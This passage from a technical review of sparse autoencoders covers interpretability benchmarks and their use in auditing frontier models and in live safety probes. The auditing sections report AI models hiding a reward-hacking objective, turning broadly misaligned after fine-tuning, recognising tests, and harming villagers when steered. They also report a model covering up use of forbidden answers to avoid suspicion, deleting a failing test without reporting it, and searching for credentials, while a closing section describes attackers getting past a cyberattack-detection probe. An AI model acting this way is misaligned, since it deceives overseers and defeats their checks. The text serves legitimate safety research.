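| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Random dictionaries do fairly well on the detection task, where guessing scores 0.5, probably because some of their tens of thousands of latents will track almost any concept by chance. On automated labelling, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

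The study's headline claim, that random baselines match trained autoencoders, rests mainly on the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned in training, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a soft-frozen latent can point strongly towards a real feature, and its encoder can be trained without constraint to detect that feature. Truly random components did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Across 30 comparisons on two models, full training did better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for detection and 20 for editing.

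The result still holds under a tighter limit. At a similarity of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned component of only 0.31, the editing score was 0.681. Benchmarks whose scores change so little under such a severe restriction can't show that a dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of the method.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

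This test is harsh because, by a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the data had. But TopK's success on the equally common features shows that the directions could be learned, and the other designs missed them while reconstructing the data fairly well.

Another weakness of average scores is that they count every latent equally, even though a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied hundreds of autoencoders and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically made up 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The latents that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Anyone who reads a circuit will encounter these latents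 more often than they would in a random sample.

### An edit that works by the wrong route

If changing a latent changes the model's answer, that seems like better evidence than a label, but Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the rest of the model adds the second and third to get its output. The first number differs between inputs, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. The second can affect the output, but it is zero on both inputs below, so the output equals the third number.

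- Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1.
- Input B gives the activation (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0.

A researcher suspects that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the answer. To test this, the researcher runs the model on input B but replaces the value of B's activation along v with A's. The dot product of A's activation, (2, 0, 1), with v is √2, so the edit adds √2 · v to B's activation and produces (1, 1, 0). The output is now 1, the same as for A.

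The test appears to succeed, but the third number, through which the model normally produces this difference, is still 0. The edit took a signal from a number that has no effect on the output and wrote it into one the model wasn't using. Neither input produces the activation (1, 1, 0) without the edit, even though the value along v came from a real input.

Copying the numbers one at a time exposes the mistake. Copying only A's first number changes B to (2, 0, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying only the second changes nothing. Copying only the third changes B to (0, 0, 1), and the output becomes 1. This check is much harder in a real model, where nobody knows in advance which parts to separate. The opposite error is also possible, because deleting a latent the model uses may have no effect if the model has a backup route to the same answer.

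Edits can also be hard to interpret because their effects vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted individual latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the model's scores for the next token. Few latents had the same effect each time. Latents connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a handful of directions. Latents that helped copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

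A latent can reflect something the model computes even if its effects on the output vary. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should promote a different word each time. A researcher therefore can't confirm such a latent by checking that it always pushes the output the same way.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued that much of this instability should be expected even if true features exist. They assume that a model has a fixed set of M directions, which they call atoms, and that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms, each multiplied by a positive strength. They also assume that the atoms differ enough that one can recover the strengths from the sum.

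If the atoms also occur in a wide enough variety of combinations, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active latents, and any dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some activations. The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked the proofs by computer.

Real dictionaries are almost certainly too small to hold every atom, so the more useful theorem concerns those. The recovery principle says that a small dictionary with a suitable L0 recovers the commonest atoms, and that a larger one keeps those and adds rarer ones. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. A well-trained dictionary of m latents is guaranteed to recover atom i if

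pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. The intuition is that blends are a false economy. Someone who usually sees a tree next to a pavement could save a word by naming the pair, but would then have trouble describing a tree in a field.

The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls as 1/i², it covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is about 360 when m is 131,072. If frequency falls as 1/i, the pattern that Anthropic's researchers tentatively saw in Claude 3 Sonnet, it covers almost none. In simulations, however, autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

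Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They used TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 90 million texts.

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match, again with a similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger sizes.
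- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets. Principal components matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific latents. For word prefixes, cities and biological species, the largest two sizes recovered every level of the hierarchy best on average.

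The last prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that general latents lost to feature splitting should return as the dictionary grows. In the 512-latent dictionary for Gemini, a latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". The closest equivalent was active on 24% at 2,048 latents and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest, so too low an L0 (the number of latents active at once) may be the main cause of splitting. This fits what researchers know about absorption, which also lets the dictionary use one fewer active latent.

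The theory is compatible with the disagreement between random starts if the shared latents are mostly the frequently active ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents most often active in one run tended to appear in all the others, with a fair number of exceptions. Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the circles. Ordinary features whose strengths rise and fall together can trace out a curve, and small sets of latents recovered curved arrangements of dates and colours.

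These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries converge on similar features. Those features could still belong to the text rather than the model, since a regularity in the text would also persist across dictionary sizes. Running the same tests on a randomised embedding model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The theorems apply to any network that meets the assumptions, but the percentages may not carry over to models that generate text. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, and developers train it so that similar texts get similar vectors. This probably makes topics like jazz or potatoes easier to find. A residual stream has a vector for every token at every layer, and these vectors carry intermediate results of computations as well as topics. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 also cast some doubt on the assumption of an exact sparse sum, because the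 formula fitted to them includes some error that remains however large the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

An embedding model's vectors are its final output, so no later layer uses them. Finding stable atoms in these vectors therefore can't show whether a network computes with those atoms, which is what circuit researchers need to know.

### Four claims that need different evidence

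Much of the argument about whether features are "real" runs together claims that Lamsiyah and colleagues separate in their October 2026 survey:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The autoencoder found a specified set of underlying features | A known answer to compare with, as in artificial data |
| Meaning | A latent's description is correct | Accurate predictions on new text, including near misses, and a description that doesn't fit other latents equally well |
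| Mechanism | The original model uses the feature in its own computation | Edits that control for reconstruction error, matching changes to the input's meaning, and tests of other possible routes |
| Usefulness | Latents help with a stated task | A comparison with strong alternatives that have the same information, and a check for side effects |

Success on one line doesn't imply success on the next. The direction v in the example above distinguishes the two inputs and reliably changes the answer, so it could work well as both a detector and a control, but it isn't how the model reaches its answer. In a language model, agreement between autoencoders trained from different random starts is only indirect evidence that they have recovered the model's own features, and even a latent that appears in every run can have the wrong label.

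## Auditing frontier models before release, 2025 and 2026

Developers mostly test a model by giving it tasks and examining what it does. These tests can miss problems that nobody thought to look for, and can mislead if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Starting in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to help with both difficulties. An auditor usually starts without a known target, so this work is closer to exploring a dataset than to the detection tasks on which simple probes had outperformed latents.

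### Looking for a planted objective

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a blind auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the scoring's designers did not intend, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

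The auditing game shows that investigators can find a model's hidden objective without being told what it is. Because the tally is by team rather than by tool, it doesn't show how much a sparse autoencoder adds to questioning the model or searching its training data. The same people also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to discourage the model from admitting it, producing 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour,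 and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

For the autoencoder tool, the team ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. Another language model discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. Goodfire had released the autoencoder's dictionary a year earlier, so the tool could reveal a planted behaviour only through concepts the dictionary already contained.

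The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they did help with one model that argued against AI regulation. Latents for regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask that model about AI policy, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

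The investigator caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The tool listed latents for the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed up this clue. The planted behaviours are also narrow, and problems that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

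### OpenAI's persona latents

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an unintended effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, one model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

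To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. It used part of the model's original training text, on the theory that the relevant concepts already existed before the bad training. It then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated, for each latent i,

change = (average zᵢ after) − (average zᵢ before)

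The team averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most. It then steered GPT-4o with each latent and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The strongest was a latent the team called "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misbehaviour. Among the models the team examined, the change in this latent alone perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

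Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so training on such advice would make the model act more like a villain in other ways too. The steering tests support this account, but one latent can't be the whole explanation. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions without making the answers less accurate, and no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

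The toxic persona latent was also an early sign of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, it became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The team also repeated the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions known to provoke bad answers. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 whose activation had increased most. An auditor could plausibly have found them by reading 100 labels, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to confirm their effect.

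The team took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for only 35 steps, with four examples in each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The team used the latents to help work out what might have gone wrong, but not in the retraining itself.

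The researchers reported faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler ways of studying activations. They acknowledged that this was an easy audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it at will, and were comparing models separated by only a short period of training.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) extended the result to four open-weight models. Steering single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found many stories about villains and domination. But relevant subject matter alone was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of AI-written text, also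 mattered.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the signs of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the company's first to include interpretability work with sparse autoencoders in its safety evaluations. A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic wrote 100 honeypots, which are invented situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in any of them, but it said in over 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour was therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

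To look for the cause, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the dictionary worked about equally well on other snapshots, they compared an early one with the final model. On the honeypots, the latent whose activity had grown most was one for fake or suspicious content. It responded to false statements and made-up terms, and promoted words such as "fake" and "fraud". The researchers measured it only on the prompts, so it could not have been reacting to the model's own remarks about being tested.

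The ranking still required human judgement, because its top ten also included latents for word fragments and for colons in structured data, which had no obvious connection to safety.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers then steered the model away from this latent, nine others for things like fiction and dreams, and four directions calculated by subtracting activations on paired prompts. One pair contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence about a real one. On the honeypots, each change made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to harmful actions, in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most had a smaller effect or none. Steering away from ten randomly chosen latents with equal force produced no harmful actions, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause them.

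Suppressing the latent for fake content had an especially clear effect in a separate set of longer conversations. In one, the model managed a mine and discovered that toxic runoff was reaching nearby villages. Normally it recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the latent suppressed, it kept maximising production even after reports of poisoned villagers.

This is good evidence that signs of a test affected the model's behaviour, but those signs explain only part of it. Suppression had no effect on harmful actions in a test involving financial crimes. In the honeypots, even the worst result stayed below the roughly 11% that Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, scored without steering. Natural variation in four of the latents only weakly predicted which responses from an earlier snapshot would be harmful. The researchers also could not rule out that some of the directions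 combined awareness of a test with ethical caution, in which case suppressing them would weaken both.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the finding and described no specific repair to the model. It concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended examining model internals as a standard part of evaluation before release. The finding also led Anthropic to repeat the experiment for later system cards. A similar comparison of snapshots for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, found nothing as worrying. Latents for AI characters in science fiction had become less active on some of the misalignment tests.

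To suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, Anthropic no longer used latents and instead took all the directions from paired prompts. The change is consistent with AxBench, where simple differences between activations steered models better than latents did, but Anthropic did not give that as its reason.

### When the deception latents are active

An active deception latent does not always mean that a model is deceiving someone on purpose, as a case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. In a test, the model used a software tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned the wrong answer, 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the right answer. Latents for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had misreported the result on purpose.

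Researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph. The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool. When it wrote its reply, a latent for numbers ending in 91, from the earlier calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output. The false report therefore seems to have come from two competing answers rather than a plan to deceive.

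The deception latents were active on the words after the wrong report. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, also described that part as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its statement as misleading after making it. The latents were useful for prompting the investigation, but the label "deception" did not explain why the model wrote 491.

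The same combination of tools helped investigate a problem Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one training episode, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, at one point blaming a demon. The training data contained the wrong answer, and training had rewarded the model for giving it. An attribution graph traced the error to a "say 48" latent that was active while the model read the problem. A latent for panic and anxiety was active during such episodes, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement-learning episodes, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. This shows that the model represented the concept of panic, but doesn't show whether it felt panic.

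Anthropic also monitored latents for awareness of being tested. One group of these latents was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. Some of these transcripts revealed faulty tasks, including one to query an essentially empty database and another to prove a false theorem. In both cases, the model also mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, so a text search might have found these transcripts too.

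### Screening training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic applied this kind of monitoring on a larger scale to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the procedure:

1. The researchers listed concepts of concern, including deception, reward hacking, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated process wrote paired examples with and without each concept, and used them to choose latents. The researchers added other latents that they had come across while reading transcripts.
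2. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each latent's highest value anywhere in the transcript. They flagged the transcript if this value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about a dishonest character.
4. Claude then searched the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst.

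The last two steps are essential because the threshold is relative to the reference set. If a new set of transcripts resembles that set, each latent will flag about 1% of them even if nothing is wrong. With 50 independent latents, about 40% of harmless transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Related latents flag some of the same transcripts, so the real figure would be lower, but still far too high for people to read every flagged transcript.

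In one transcript the procedure identified as a problem, the model searched its files for information about how its work would be graded while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The workaround was harmless in itself, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, much as training on bad car advice had led to general misbehaviour in OpenAI's experiments.

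Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that it found this way, but never used the latents directly as a training signal. Penalising a model whenever a deception latent was active might teach it to represent deception differently instead of deceiving less, and the latent would no longer work as a monitor.

All of this work, including the monitoring, was done before release, on transcripts from training, tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Reviewers could take their time, compare several tools and discard false alarms. A monitor in a live product has to assess conversations as they happen, at an acceptable cost, and its mistakes affect users. Anthropic's examples show that latents can lead reviewers to misbehaviour, but not what share of it the latents would catch, which someone running a live monitor would need to know.

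### What the latents explained and missed

The case studies of Mythos Preview come from early versions, and Anthropic believes the behaviour became much rarer in the final version. In one episode, researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It then submitted that answer but widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

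The latents helped to distinguish an honest mistake from the cover-up that followed. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, followed by latents for avoiding suspicion.

The missing latents are weaker evidence than the active ones, as another episode shows. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file without mentioning this in its report. An activation verbalizer, Anthropic's later name for its activation oracle, described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader and suspected that the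 dictionary was too small to include one. Verbalizers can invent details, so this comparison isn't decisive, but the grader came up on too many tokens for Anthropic to dismiss it.

A latent may be active and accurately labelled without pushing the model towards the behaviour its label describes. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched the computer's memory for them. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering the model away from this latent made it do the task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also made the search less common, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

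Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is forbidden. Weak activation may raise the action as an option, while strong activation triggers a refusal. Whatever the mechanism, switching off latents with alarming labels to make a model safer could remove part of what makes it refuse.

Simpler tools did better on some questions. The researchers looked for representations that changed how often the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They tested latents alongside directions for emotions and character traits, which they had calculated by comparing activations on different texts. The reliable effects came from the emotion and character directions. The researchers also tried to find out how post-training had made some misbehaviour more common. They struggled to link the changes to particular latents, partly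 because a latent's effects often changed during training. In some cases they found the source by searching the training data for key phrases from the misbehaviour.

### One set of latents for a whole turn

By mid-2026, reading the latents had become a problem. An ordinary autoencoder with 100 active latents per token produces 50,000 activations for a 500-token reply, and many of them concern grammar or individual words.

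Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to reduce this number. They described turn-averaged autoencoders in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results published that June. For a turn of T tokens, meaning one complete message from the user or the assistant, they first average the activations:

x_avg = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/T

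They then train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct x_avg. With the same L0, the whole reply in the example above would have 100 active latents instead of 50,000.

A comparison of ordinary and turn-averaged latents used the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. The turn-averaged method still produced such latents on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

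Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the two sets of latents in two tests. In the discrimination test, it used the latents to identify the right turn among ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal exact words. In the coverage test, it judged the turn-averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The coverage result depends on a language model's subjective judgment, and neither test measured whether auditors find more problems with turn-averaged latents.

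Averaging also dilutes features that appear only briefly. If a feature is present on one token of a 500-token reply, the average contains only 1/500 of its strength. The procedure for Mythos Preview used each latent's highest value instead, so a brief activation could still get the whole transcript flagged. An auditor could use turn-averaged latents to choose which conversations to read and ordinary latents to find the important words, but the first stage might miss a short dangerous step in a long, routine reply.

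## Sparse autoencoders in live products

In May 2024, a few days after publishing its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to a copy of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. Templeton and colleagues had earlier fixed this latent (number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary) at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's announcement of the public version, *Golden Gate Claude*, does not give the value used there.

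When users asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic had not added an instruction to the prompt or retrained the model.

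Anthropic called Golden Gate Claude a research demonstration, warned that it might behave in jarring ways, and took it offline after 24 hours. People enjoyed it because the steering affected everything it said, but a commercial steering feature would have to change one aspect of the answers without affecting the rest. The demonstration also provides little evidence of how well the latent detects mentions of the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, a typical passage that activates this latent is irrelevant to the bridge. This problem isn't visible when the latent is fixed far above its usual range, but a product that used it to find mentions of the bridge would need a high activation threshold.

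### Goodfire's interface and API

In September 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire opened a chat interface that let users choose and adjust latents themselves. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an autoencoder at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3 8B, trained with the original ReLU and sparsity penalty. To suggest which latents to change, the interface estimated how much each one had raised the score of a token in the reply, compared with the average score of all possible tokens. Users could set a latent anywhere between its highest recorded value and the negative of that value. The interface added the reconstruction error back after each edit.

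Adjusting some latents steered the model reliably, while adjusting others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspected that the cause was cross-layer superposition, in which later layers compute the rest of a feature after the edit. The dictionary also contained groups of latents that responded to much the same inputs. Turning up one latent was usually enough to add a behaviour, but removing a behaviour often required turning down several. This makes steering less convenient for products, where the aim is often to stop a model from doing something.

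A dictionary trained on a million chat conversations gave better latents for steering than one trained on web text. Goodfire thought that many influential latents act on special tokens, absent from web text, that mark the structure of a conversation. Those latents were the hardest to label, because Claude tended to describe the token and miss the information stored there.

In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a programming interface (API) that gave developers similar controls over Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

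The announcement described several demonstrations. One raised a refusal latent whenever other latents indicated a jailbreak. Another judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three latents, including "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". Goodfire also opened a public image tool built on an autoencoder for the image generator SDXL-Turbo. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* describes the tool.

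In a notice dated February 2026 on its page about the chat interface, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated both the interface and the API, but gave no reason. In April 2025, it had described the Llama service as an early application of a broader platform. API Evangelist, in its directory entry *Goodfire*, describes the company as consolidating its work into a platform called Silico, which also covers life sciences and robotics. That suggests a change of business, but doesn't show whether weak steering, low demand or cost contributed to it. The dictionaries did not depend on the service, because Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had made them freely available in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

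### Rakuten's detector of personal information

Rakuten, one of Ember's early partners, wanted to remove personal information from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes the detector that the two companies built. It had to be cheap enough to run on every message, and failing to detect personal information was worse than raising a false alarm. The team had to train it entirely on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy.

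The detector works in three steps:

1. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message alongside the model that writes the reply.
2. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns each token's activation at the end of layer 12 into a code with 32,768 latents, eight times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. The detector has no use for the decoder, since it never rebuilds the activation.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classifies each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

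The team compared this SAE probe with probes on raw activations, attention probes, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. The tests used synthetic messages like those in training, others altered to resemble real traffic, and real Rakuten messages in English and Japanese. The SAE probe found more personal information than the other probes, and its performance held up much better on real messages.

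DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. An exact match requires the right boundaries for the whole item, while a partial match requires the detector to flag at least half of the item's tokens as personal information of any kind. Neither measure quite captures Rakuten's need to prevent leaks of personal information. A detector that flags six tokens of a ten-token address gets a partial match but lets the other four through. If it flags all ten and a neighbouring comma, it fails the exact test even though nothing would leak.

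The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the information. Goodfire doesn't specify whether those scores come from real or synthetic messages. The probe performed comparably to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 used as judges, at about a tenth of the cost of GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth of the cost of Opus. These figures make a good case for probing a small model, but not for using SAE latents in particular, since Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations offer the same savings. The probe's lead over prompting also partly reflects its training on labelled examples.

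Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. But it argues that with probes, a company already running the second model can add detectors at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing ones. Raw-activation probes share this advantage, so the reasons to use latents are their higher accuracy in these tests and the ability to check what the detector relies on. Goodfire reports that the latents were very interpretable, but did not publish that analysis.

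Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of sparse autoencoders as a guardrail for language models. Employees of both companies wrote the account of the deployment together, and its results come from tests run before the launch. Error rates from the live service would be more informative, especially if measured by someone with no stake in the product.

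### Why the result differed from earlier studies

Goodfire was surprised that the latents won, since SAE probes had lost most earlier comparisons. It suggests four possible reasons:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- Earlier dictionaries mostly had 32 latents per dimension. Having only eight may reduce feature splitting and help a probe generalise from a small training set.
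- The detector classifies individual tokens, whereas the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

Goodfire's tests by language fit the last explanation. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed setting but not in English alone, and the earlier studies mostly used English. The tests give little support to the explanation based on dictionary size, because the SAE probes did better in Japanese even though that dictionary had 32 latents per dimension. However, the Japanese dictionary came from a different version of Llama, and the Japanese test did not include the move to real messages, where Goodfire expected size to matter.

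The type of classifier may also have affected the results. A decision tree usually splits the data on one number at a time, which suits latents better than the coordinates of the residual stream. In the main comparison, the team allowed for this by trying three types of classifier and keeping the best for each kind of input. For raw activations, the best was XGBoost, which is also based on trees.

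The team's tests with faulty training labels also favoured latents, but these tests were less careful. Nearly all of them used random forests for both kinds of probe, although XGBoost had worked better on raw activations. The faults were also mild in one respect, because even a wrong label still marked the token as sensitive. They changed one kind of personal information into another, such as a name into an address.

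### Activation probes in Gemini and Claude

Google has disclosed much more about how its monitors work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. All the probes in the study read raw activations from a middle layer. Their design builds on the attention probe that Kantamneni and colleagues introduced as a stronger competitor to SAE probes.

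Long prompts caused the most trouble. A Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens, but the team trained mainly on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request. Suppose that 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt ask for an attack and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt whose tokens all score −1.

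The design the team selected takes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example would be 5. Taking a maximum carries its own risk, because a long prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. The results for several methods show both problems:

| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
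|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 parallel scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each short request inside a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. When Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google's monitor is therefore useful as a first check that takes little compute, but determined attackers can still get past it.

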